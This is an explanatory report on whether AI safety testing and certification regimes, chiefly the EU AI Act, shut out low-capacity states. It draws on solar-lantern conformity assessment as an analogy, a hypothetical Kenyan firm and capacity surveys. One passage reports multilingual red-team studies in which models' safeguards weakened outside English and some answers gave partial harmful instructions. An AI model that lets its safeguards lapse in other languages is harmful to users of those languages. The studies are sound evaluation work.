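# Whether AI safety standards exclude low-capacity states from global governance

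## What does a country need to take part in a testing-based AI safety regime?

AI safety standards set requirements for AI systems or describe how to test them. Governments have begun to write such requirements into law and ask for proof that a system meets them, as the European Union has done in its AI Act. The proof may be a test result, an outside audit, a certificate, or a decision by a regulator that other regulators trust.

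A country needs institutions to produce and evaluate test-based proof of safety. A low-capacity state lacks the laboratories, accredited bodies, skilled staff or budget to test products or to supervise those who do; it need not be small or poor. Rules that depend on proof may shut such states out of the AI trade and out of decisions about AI. The rules may also help these states, since a weak regulator could use tests that somebody else has paid for. Products much older than AI have raised the same problem, and a simple one can show how proof gets from a manufacturer to a foreign official.

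### From written requirement to accepted certificate

Poor-quality solar lanterns for households without grid electricity are a problem across sub-Saharan Africa. According to the government guide *Standards for Stand-Alone Solar* (2020), many products there stop working within weeks or months of purchase.

The chain starts with a standard, a document of agreed requirements or methods. For solar lanterns it comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical goods. VeraSol's *Conformity Assessment for Off-Grid Solar Products* (2022) explains that one IEC document sets the quality requirements (accurate performance figures on the packaging, overload protection, water resistance and a proper warranty) and a companion document describes how laboratories measure them. Standards are voluntary, but requirements that a law makes compulsory are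 called technical regulations. *Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) in the WTO*, a page from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), takes this distinction from the World Trade Organization's TBT Agreement. By May 2020 Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania had made standards for small solar lanterns compulsory, while Malawi, Mozambique, Somalia and Zimbabwe had not. To reach this stage a country needs a standards bureau and a committee of people who know the product.

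Someone then has to test the lantern. The full test uses a random sample of 18 lanterns and takes about four months. A manufacturer can order a cheaper screening test that uses three lanterns and takes six weeks, but its results do not count as proof because the sample is small and the company supplies it. Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows a product meets the requirements, from a firm's own declaration to a full outside examination.

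A laboratory report contains only measurements, so a third party may have to confirm that they meet the standard. The International Organization for Standardization's page *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. VeraSol, once a World Bank programme, has been the certifier for lanterns. More than 75 million units of VeraSol-certified products have sold worldwide, according to CLASP's *VeraSol*, and in 2026 the programme is passing certification to commercial partners. The equivalent of a certifier under EU law is a notified body, which a member state designates to carry out third-party assessment.

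Testing and certifying bodies must also be checked, since anyone can issue a certificate. Accreditation is formal confirmation that such a body is competent, and laboratories must meet the ISO 17025 standard to get it. Most accreditation bodies are national, and they evaluate one another. Since 1 January 2026, a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), has run the worldwide arrangement under which they accept each other's work, with help from regional groups, including one for Africa and one for southern Africa. If a country has no accreditation body, its laboratories have to seek accreditation from a foreign one, or officials elsewhere will have little reason to believe their reports.

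Finally, the lantern crosses a border. Before it leaves for Kenya or Ethiopia, a company authorised by the importing government reads the exporter's test report and certificates, inspects the consignment and issues a certificate of conformity. Customs officers check the papers and the goods on arrival. VeraSol gives officials seven questions to ask about a test report: does it cover the same product, did the laboratory use the right methods, has the report expired, how many samples were there, where did they come from, is the laboratory accredited, and did it run every necessary test? An official who can answer these questions doesn't need a laboratory. So a country that uses test results but doesn't produce them needs fairly little: a legal power to refuse goods and some people who can tell a good report from a bad one. It also helps to have inspectors, who can take six or more lanterns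 from shops and send them for a fresh test. A product that fails can lose its certificate.

A country's quality infrastructure has five parts: metrology (the science of measurement), standardisation, accreditation, conformity assessment and, in regulated areas, market surveillance. Ten international bodies and the World Bank agreed on this definition in 2017, and it appears in *Quality infrastructure*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

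### Three ways to use another country's tests

Few countries could afford the whole chain for every product, and they have three main ways of sharing it.

Harmonisation means that several countries adopt the same requirements. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), a guide from a forum of medical device regulators, gives the example of CE marking, which also appears on phone chargers. The EU's members share one set of technical requirements where they might have had 27. Lighting Global's *IEC Adopts Standards for Standalone Solar Energy Kits* predicts that suppliers of solar products could likewise design and test a product once and then sell it in several markets.

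Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries accept each other's test results or certificates, or sometimes each other's requirements. The European Commission's *EU launches tool to help exporters seize benefits of Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2023) describes an EU firm that has a certifying body in the EU check its exports against Canadian rules, so it avoids paying a Canadian body to check them again. Certifiers of household electrical goods have a version with many member countries, and IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* gives its ideal as "one product, one test, one mark". Countries can keep different rules, but each needs certifying bodies that the others trust, and a low-capacity state may have none.

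Regulatory reliance requires less of a country. A regulator bases its decision on another regulator's assessment but remains responsible for that decision, according to the definition in WHO's *Good reliance practices and examples pharmacovigilance and lot release* (2020). Singapore does this with medical devices. If a foreign regulator on Singapore's list has already approved a blood-pressure monitor, for example, the manufacturer sends proof of the approval and a summary of the technical documents, and Singapore shortens its own review. Its officials can still ask for more information or refuse approval. IMDRF notes that a regulator can set up reliance without harmonised rules. The regulator still needs staff who know where the foreign assessment might not fit local conditions.

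### When the product is an AI system

Several of the seven questions for a lantern's test report become hard to answer if the product is a chatbot.

One difficulty is that AI systems keep changing after they are tested. Under the VeraSol scheme, a lantern's test results are valid for two years. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an audit of an AI system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because the developer adjusts the model or the software around it, or because people start using it differently. The paper is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, which it defines as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. It proposes that findings should lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail, and that automated monitoring should run between the deeper reviews. An importing country therefore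 needs someone who can keep checking whether a report's findings still hold, or who knows whom to ask.

The same system can also behave worse in one language than in another. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models and develop methods for doing so, tested this with other government offices in a joint exercise involving eight countries and the EU. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, in ten languages. Safeguards outside English were usually slightly weaker, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. In Kiswahili and several other languages, some answers opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. The exercise had few annotators and counted a single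 run per language, so its figures are only indicative.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a smaller study, found a sharper contrast. Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts in the other languages, about 9 per cent. Another model graded the answers, and with only 75 English requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 4 per cent. Both studies used models well behind the strongest of late 2026, for which the gap may be different. Still, an English-language test is weaker evidence for a regulator in Kenya or Nigeria than for one in Britain, and translating the questions word for word does not solve this problem. Vij and colleagues conclude that people have to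 adapt the prompts to each language and culture. This work requires native speakers, whom some low-capacity states can supply and most foreign laboratories cannot.

A country also needs permission to test closed models. Anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight model and test it, just as an inspector who doubts a lantern can buy another one. But a closed model runs on its developer's machines, and outsiders see only what the developer lets them see. Brundage and colleagues find that developers who share non-public information with assessors usually do so under individual contracts, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. This raises a similar concern to the screening test in which the manufacturer supplies the samples. White-box access, which allows the deepest kind of examination, lets evaluators study a model's inner workings as well as its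 answers. As of January 2026, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators had not piloted it on any closed model.

The accreditation step is also largely missing. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field create an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI and a body to audit the auditors. An official who wants to know whether a foreign AI tester is competent has no equivalent of the lantern official's list of accredited laboratories.

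According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a country that wants to do its own testing needs computing power, access to the models, test data, scoring tools, and the funding and agreements that keep all of these available over time. Money alone is not enough, because they say evaluators must also be free to choose their methods and publish their findings without pressure from the developer or whoever provides the computers.

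### Four meanings of exclusion

People who say that standards exclude poorer or weaker countries can have quite different complaints in mind:

1. The country's firms cannot sell abroad, because they cannot obtain a test result or certificate that the importing country accepts.
2. Its government cannot check the AI systems that its people import.
3. It has no say in what the rules require.
4. The rules do not reach AI activity on its territory. This is a matter of coverage, the share of relevant developers, users, places and harms that a set of rules reaches.

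A country can have one of these problems without the others. For example, a state's only AI company might sell a customer-service chatbot in Europe and keep its access to that market by paying a European body for the certificate. The same state's health ministry might buy a diagnostic assistant from abroad that nobody on its staff can test in the local language.

In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, staff of Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Kenya therefore had some say in what the test covered, but the public record doesn't show that it could have run the test alone. It is unknown whether Kenya lacked the means or just took on a different part of the work.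 Canada, a rich country, also has no documented model run in any of the network's three published exercises.

Common standards may help weak regulators, which would count against all four complaints. *Standards for Stand-Alone Solar* lists among the benefits of IEC standards that a national bureau need not invest in or manage testing facilities, because accredited laboratories elsewhere do the testing. The paper also notes that many governments lack the budget to adopt and enforce standards, that technical experts are scarce, and that badly run checks can raise the cost of imports. Despite these problems, a bureau with no laboratory can still reject a substandard solar lantern.

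A ministry with no AI evaluators may not be able to turn back a bad AI system the way an official can turn back a bad lantern. The official can expect the lantern in the shop to be the same product the laboratory tested, and if there is any doubt, an inspector can have six more examined. An importer of an open-weight model is in a similar position, since the downloaded file doesn't change and any competent laboratory can run it. When a model runs on a developer's servers, the ministry depends on the developer to keep it the same as the version tested and to allow a second test.

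## Which AI rules require proof of conformity, and what do they ask of a foreign firm?

Of the AI laws now in force, the European Union's AI Act is the most similar to the regime for solar lanterns. It has compulsory requirements, European standards, notified bodies and a CE mark. Article 2 covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A provider is a firm or person that develops a system, or has somebody else develop it, and sells it under its own name.

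Most AI systems need no proof of conformity, because the EU AI Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. It also bans a few practices and requires disclosure for some other systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. AI covered by these laws is high-risk if it is either the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product law also requires an outside assessment.

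### Who may assess their own system

In seven of the eight areas of Annex III to the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems. The European Commission's *Article 43*, the Act's provision on conformity assessment, sets out a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as documented.

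Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or "common specifications". Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has accepted as matching the law, and common specifications are a substitute that the Commission can write itself. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of the standard, a notified body must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. The provider can choose any notified body in the EU, unless police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, in which case a public supervisor carries out the examination.

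AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure that the product law already prescribes. For example, a company that sells diagnostic software as a medical device usually needs a notified body under the EU's medical device rules, and that body must now check the AI requirements in the same assessment. The body must have shown that it is competent to do this, and it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds AI keeps that option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. Machinery is no longer part of this system, and the Commission will instead write AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

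These product rules come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

A provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after its sale, changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the original documentation do not count as substantial. The Act includes this exemption because AI systems change faster than certificates expire, but it depends heavily on how well a provider can predict its own updates.

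### Late dates, late standards

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would generally have applied from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In its recitals, the lawmakers justified the change by saying that standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late, which had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

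A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A foreign firm therefore has a reason to enter the EU market before December 2027, though a credit model that needs a redesign every year or two would not stay exempt for long.

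European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, which the bodies also missed. They have since produced EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October 2026.

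According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, following a published standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed whether the text reflects the Act and cited it in the Official Journal. An authority that disagrees then has to show why. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents and 35 in development from the same European committee. Of these, EN 18286 is so far the only harmonised standard under the Act.

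The rest are drafts. The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the cybersecurity standard (*prEN 18282*) in January 2027 and the logging standard (*prEN 18229-1*) in May 2027. If the Commission takes three months over the logging standard, as it did with EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect around September 2027, three months before the rules start. Another delay would leave firms with no time to apply it.

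CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to save time, a draft with a positive result at the comment stage can skip the formal vote, and the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. A firm may thus build its paperwork around a first edition while the committee is already writing the second. The process has drawn criticism from inside the EU as well. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request to the Commission about the openness of the bodies that write these standards.

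A biometrics firm can assess itself only if standards for the Act's technical requirements on data, accuracy, oversight and security have legal effect, and none does yet. EN 18286 covers quality management, which the Act treats separately. If the rules applied today, every biometric provider would need assessment by a notified body.

It is uncertain how many notified bodies the member states have designated under the Act. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish and update a list of them. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind even in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies, at least for AI in medical devices. The Omnibus is meant to speed up designation by allowing a single application from bodies that already work under product laws. It also sorts designations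 by type of system, with separate codes for remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, among others. A body that qualifies for one code may not be able to take a client who needs another, so some types of system could have too few bodies even if the list is long.

### General-purpose and frontier models

Developers don't need a third-party certificate to sell a general-purpose model in the EU, however powerful the model is. The Act covers these models, which include those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, in a separate chapter that has applied since August 2025. Developers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training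 uses more than a certain amount of computation, the developer must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

No harmonised standards exist for these duties, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one commitment in the Code, under which a developer assigns four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The developer must give each role staff, money, information and computing power. A developer that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with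 following a harmonised standard.

The Commission provides the outside check on general-purpose models after they go on sale. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, restrict the model's sale and fine the developer. The AI Office's role overlaps with the certificate system in one case, when a company builds certain high-risk systems on its own general-purpose model and such a system needs an outside assessment before sale. The AI Office is then responsible for the assessment and passes the work to a notified body at the company's expense.

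The strictest certification rules therefore fall on fairly ordinary products, such as face recognition and medical software, while developers of the most capable models evaluate their own models under the Commission's supervision. This has little effect on a low-capacity state's exports, because hardly any firm there trains frontier models. It affects imports more, because the EU produces no certificate for a chatbot that an official in Nairobi or Dhaka could ask to see.

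### A Kenyan firm sells to a European lender

Suppose a Nairobi company with 30 employees has software that scores loan applicants, and a bank in the EU wants to buy it once the rules apply. Annex III lists credit scoring of individuals under essential services, so the company assesses its own conformity. Later it offers the bank a second product, which compares faces on branch cameras with a watchlist of known fraudsters. This is remote biometric identification, and the bank would have to determine separately whether data-protection law allows it. The table covers the case where the biometric standards are still incomplete.

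| What the company needs | Credit scoring | Face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation: design, data, risk management, human oversight, logging, signed test reports | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management system | Yes | Yes, with audits by the notified body |
| Instructions for the bank | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for monitoring the system after sale | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU, with a written mandate | Yes | Yes |
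| Outside assessment before sale | None | Notified body examines the documentation and can test the system |
| Certificate | None | Yes, for up to four years, then renewal |
| EU declaration of conformity, kept for 10 years | Yes | Yes |
| CE marking | Yes | Yes, with the notified body's number |
| Entry in the EU database | Yes | Yes |

*EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a compliance guide, notes that a system that has passed its assessment still cannot go on sale until the provider has drawn up the declaration, added the mark and registered the system.

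The credit product needs no outside testing before the sale, so Kenya needs no accredited AI laboratory, and Kenyan officials have no role. The company's representative in Europe keeps copies of the documents and answers to the authorities. The bank must assess the product's effect on people's fundamental rights, as the Act requires of anyone who uses a credit-scoring system on individuals. The supervisor can still ask for the file at any time and act if it is poor.

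The data requirement is harder to meet. A high-risk system's training and test data must reflect the place where people will use it, as far as its purpose requires. A company that trained its model on Kenyan mobile-money records would need evidence that the model works for borrowers in, say, Portugal, and could probably get that evidence only from a European lender. If the company has built its product on another firm's AI model, it also needs a written agreement with that firm about the information and technical access it requires. The Omnibus has made breaches of that duty punishable by fines, which may help a small customer in its dealings with a large developer.

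For face recognition, the company must find and pay a notified body, which can ask for the training and test data, order more tests or run its own. A Kenyan certifier could do this work only if an agreement between Kenya and the EU allowed it. The company could avoid this problem by instead selling software that verifies a customer's identity, for example by comparing a selfie with an identity card. Such software does not count as high-risk biometrics under Annex III, and it is probably more useful to a lender.

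### What compliance might cost

The official cost figures are forecasts made before the Act was adopted. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission predicted that the supplier of an average high-risk system priced at €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, which together make up 5 to 9 per cent of the price. The user would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

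These averages assume that a company already has much of the necessary organisation. A study that informed the impact assessment, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, forecast that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A 30-person firm with a single product could spend more on the system than on the product.

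In *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) attributes to the Commission a later estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, which is higher than the Commission's averages. The article comes from a trade news site, so its figure deserves less weight than the impact assessment. None of these forecasts includes the extra expenses of a firm in Nairobi, such as the fee for a European representative. Nobody can yet compare the forecasts with actual spending, because the rules do not apply until December 2027.

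The Omnibus lowers costs for small companies. They may use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies have to accept, and may meet parts of the quality management rules in a simpler way. The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise depends on staff numbers and finances, so a Kenyan company can qualify. But the Act gives small firms priority in regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out a system under an authority's supervision, only if they have a registered office or branch in the EU.

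### Certificates that buyers ask for

Our Nairobi company may still have to produce a certificate for its credit product, because the bank wants one. The Act requires internal control for credit scoring, so the company cannot choose to have a notified body certify the product. It can offer the bank a private certificate instead.

The standard usually cited is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 that covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and internal audits. An independent certification body audits the company against it. No EU law requires the certificate, which gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act and does not mean that anyone has tested a particular model for safety. A buyer can still make it a condition of the contract, and a supplier who refuses loses the sale. This can hurt a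 firm from a low-capacity state more than its European rival, since a bank may accept a well-known local supplier's word but ask an unfamiliar one for a certificate. It is hard to measure how often this happens because the terms of private contracts are rarely public.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's law but relies less on formal proof. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for example in loan decisions or hiring, must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. The law encourages them to seek certification but does not make it a condition of sale. Public bodies must give certified products priority, however, so a foreign supplier without a certificate is at a disadvantage in government contracts. Large foreign providers must also appoint a representative in Korea, but our Kenyan firm would be far too small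 for this requirement to apply.

China requires proof of conformity for the products on which the EU imposes no such requirement. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical document, the provider, or someone it hires, tests the service on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover China's list of risks, beginning with political content, so passing requires fluent Chinese and a good knowledge of what the censors object to. These rules would not cover a credit-scoring tool for a bank's internal use.

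### Where the outside certificate is an obstacle

Compulsory certification can delay an exporter in two markets, biometric identification and products such as medical devices. A foreign firm in these markets competes with European firms for the same notified bodies and has none at home to use. However, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the manufacturer of a regulated product counts as the provider of the AI safety component inside it. A Kenyan developer could therefore supply its software to a German device maker, which would handle the assessment. But the German company would then hold the certificate, own the brand and control the relationship with the customer.

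The Act does not require a certifier for AI that scores loans, sorts job applications or marks exams, so the claim that it shuts out poorer countries' AI firms because they lack certifiers is overstated. The obstacles for these uses are the cost of the paperwork, the shortage of European data and buyers' distrust. An accredited AI laboratory in Nairobi would not directly remove any of them, although its reports might reduce the distrust. Poor states are also not the only ones that struggle, since EU members, which include some of the richest countries in the world, failed to set up their authorities on time.

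Article 43 allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas, including credit. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

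## Which countries can test AI systems and help write the standards?

Most governments have less money and fewer specialists than the EU members that were late in setting up their AI authorities. Researchers have tried to measure the difference by interviewing testers, counting computers and published audits, and checking which institutions each country has. All of these methods work worst for the weakest states, where researchers can find the least evidence.

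### What a test costs

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias that the non-profit Partnership on AI published in February 2026, draws on interviews with 20 people who test or audit AI systems in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. It describes shortages of time, computing power, skills and access to models. The interviewees work for civil society groups, auditing firms and universities, so the brief lacks regulators' own views, and 20 interviews are too few to establish how common these shortages are.

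A bias test in India shows why adapting a benchmark takes so long. BBQ, a widely used benchmark, measures how often a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people from different groups. It covers nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and disability, but not caste. To adapt it, evaluators in India first removed, changed or added question templates by hand. Human annotators checked whether the templates made sense in an Indian setting. Software then translated them into seven Indian languages, and human translators corrected the result. The team also had to design new scoring measures before it could test any models. Dias estimates that developing and running such tests can take several months or more.

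If the first team to work in a language publishes its test, the next team can reuse it, so the first team bears most of the cost.

Very few countries have much computing power, but it is easier to buy than local knowledge. According to a study that Dias cites, the United States has 75 per cent of the world's GPU clusters, the groups of specialised chips that train and run large models, and China has another 15 per cent. Only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI, but testers can rent chips abroad for about $500 to $64,000 a month. Testing a medium-sized or large model usually takes at least four to eight GPUs.

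Stanford University's HELM, a large set of benchmarks, shows roughly what thorough testing requires. Its researchers ran 30 models through 42 scenarios. They paid $38,001 in access fees for the closed models and used about 19,500 hours of GPU time for the open ones, enough to keep eight GPUs busy for some 100 days. A ministry testing one chatbot would need a small fraction of that. Dias's interviewees saw the lack of computing power as a major obstacle. It probably is for a charity or a university group, but a government that can pay the staff can usually rent the machines.

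Renting them may create a legal problem, because test data often contain personal information. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, has to obey Kenya's data protection law and other African countries' rules against sending data abroad. It therefore uses federated learning, which keeps the data on local devices, together with blockchain encryption. Both are expensive and hard to set up, and Dias suggests that simply anonymising the data could have protected people equally well for far less money.

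Certification bodies in many developing countries also lack the money and staff to add AI to their work, according to one interviewee. Dias adds that skilled people often leave for better-paid jobs in rich countries.

### Few audits and few buyers

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published outside audits and assessments of AI systems over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 known algorithms. The audits cluster in India and a few Latin American countries, and the paper found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. In Britain, by contrast, a 2024 government study identified 524 firms that sell AI testing and related services.

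The count leaves out unpublished work, including two audits in Latin America by Eticas, the authors' organisation, whose clients never released the reports. Eticas also did much of the work that the count includes. The paper recommends that funders pay for more audits, which would benefit Eticas.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the shortage more to a lack of money than to a lack of skill. They argue that capacity grows where there is funded demand for it, and that no major funder of AI in these regions requires an independent evaluation as a condition of its support. Their own record gives this view some support. With a German development programme, Eticas assessed thirteen systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, including a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda and a landslide warning system in Rwanda, and found problems in every system that the developers could fix. These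 were light reviews, not full audits, but they show that useful testing is possible in low-resource settings. One of Dias's interviewees also links testing to demand, saying that in developing countries mainly companies with foreign clients get their AI tested, because of laws such as the EU AI Act.

Money does not guarantee access to AI systems. Amnesty International has funds and skilled staff, but it was refused access when it tried to audit a data-matching system that the Indian state of Telangana uses. It could publish only its method and its human rights findings.

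Some countries also seem to have the money but spend it elsewhere. Dias reports initial allocations for AI trust and safety of about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. In 2025 the safety institutes of the United States, Britain, the EU and Canada received between $36.5 million and $82 million each. The comparison is rough because the sums may cover different activities and periods, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average institute's budget at only $10 million. But India's national AI mission has about $1.25 billion and Brazil's AI plan about $4.25 billion, so each country's safety allocation equals less than 0.2 per cent of that sum. A poorer state without such a plan has less AI funding that it could redirect to safety.

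The shortage also affects firms that need a certificate. A European bank might require our Nairobi company to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, but almost all the bodies that accredit certifiers for it are in rich countries. India's national accreditation body has only recently begun to adapt its procedures. The Nairobi company would therefore probably have to hire a certifier with foreign accreditation.

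### Twenty-four countries and the ones left out

The broadest recent comparison of governments is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge led the project. They searched public sources for evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute and whether anyone there has published the results of red-teaming a specific model (deliberately trying to make it misbehave). They combined the answers into 22 indicators, graded from S (the highest) down to D.

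About two-thirds of the countries earned one of the top two grades for setting standards, fewer than 40 per cent for red-teaming and safety audits, and about a fifth for controls on how developers deploy their systems. High-income countries did much better overall. The upper-middle-income countries and the poorer group had similar results, although the poorer group was weaker in technical testing.

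That poorer group consists of Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Each country's grade on an indicator makes up a third of the group's result, and India, which has a safety institute and a large software industry, is not typical of low-capacity states. The other 21 countries are high-income or upper-middle-income. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Costa Rica are not included. The researchers chose countries partly for the availability of public information, which tends to leave out the governments with the least capacity. They warn against extending the results to other countries. A "no" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they searched.

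*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws and official guidance in places that have no developer of frontier AI but have some influence as markets or rule-makers. It finds that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. A government without a testing laboratory can write such a law, but its officials would depend on the developer or a foreign body for the test results the law requires.

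Richer countries in the sample also have gaps. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI are allowed to act on what they find, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The working paper records what the law requires, so it can't show how well anyone carries out tests.

### Who gets into the room

Membership rules can formally exclude a country from the bodies that write AI rules. A country that is allowed to take part can still be excluded in practice if it lacks the people, money or evidence to contribute.

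Many early AI governance initiatives had limited membership. Dias cites a UN advisory body's 2024 count of participation in seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly developing countries, took part in none.

CEN and CENELEC write the European standards for the AI Act, and their voting members are national standards organisations in Europe. Kenya therefore has no vote on the standards that will determine whether our Nairobi company may assess its own face-recognition product.

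The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI negotiations somewhat more widely. The resulting treaty, a convention on AI, human rights and democracy, obliges governments to manage AI risks but contains no test methods. Eleven non-member states helped to negotiate it: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Schwab and colleagues point out that none of them were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final. A state that took no part in the negotiations can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if the Council invites it with the consent of every party.

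The network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is smaller still. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members, of which only Kenya and Singapore are in the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. Since Singapore is rich, Dias counts Kenya as the only developing country. The other members include Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. India and China have safety institutes or similar agencies but do not belong, and it is unclear whether either has asked to join.

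As a member, Kenya has taken part in the network's joint tests, including the one that covered Kiswahili and the one for which Kenyan staff wrote tasks on fraud. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) calls this participation an encouraging first step, along with a sandbox in which Kenya's Communications Authority supervises new AI applications. But Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems, contribute benchmarks and run its own tests. Orembo sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, so he knows the situation well but also has a stake in it. Joining the network does not entitle Kenya to look inside closed models, and even the established institutes often rely on voluntary arrangements with companies to examine unreleased models.

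SC 42, the committee in which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly write AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, has the most open membership. A national standards body can join as a participating member or as an observer. Participating members must vote on drafts and are expected to contribute to meetings. Observers receive documents and may comment, but their votes do not count towards the two-thirds majority needed to approve a draft.

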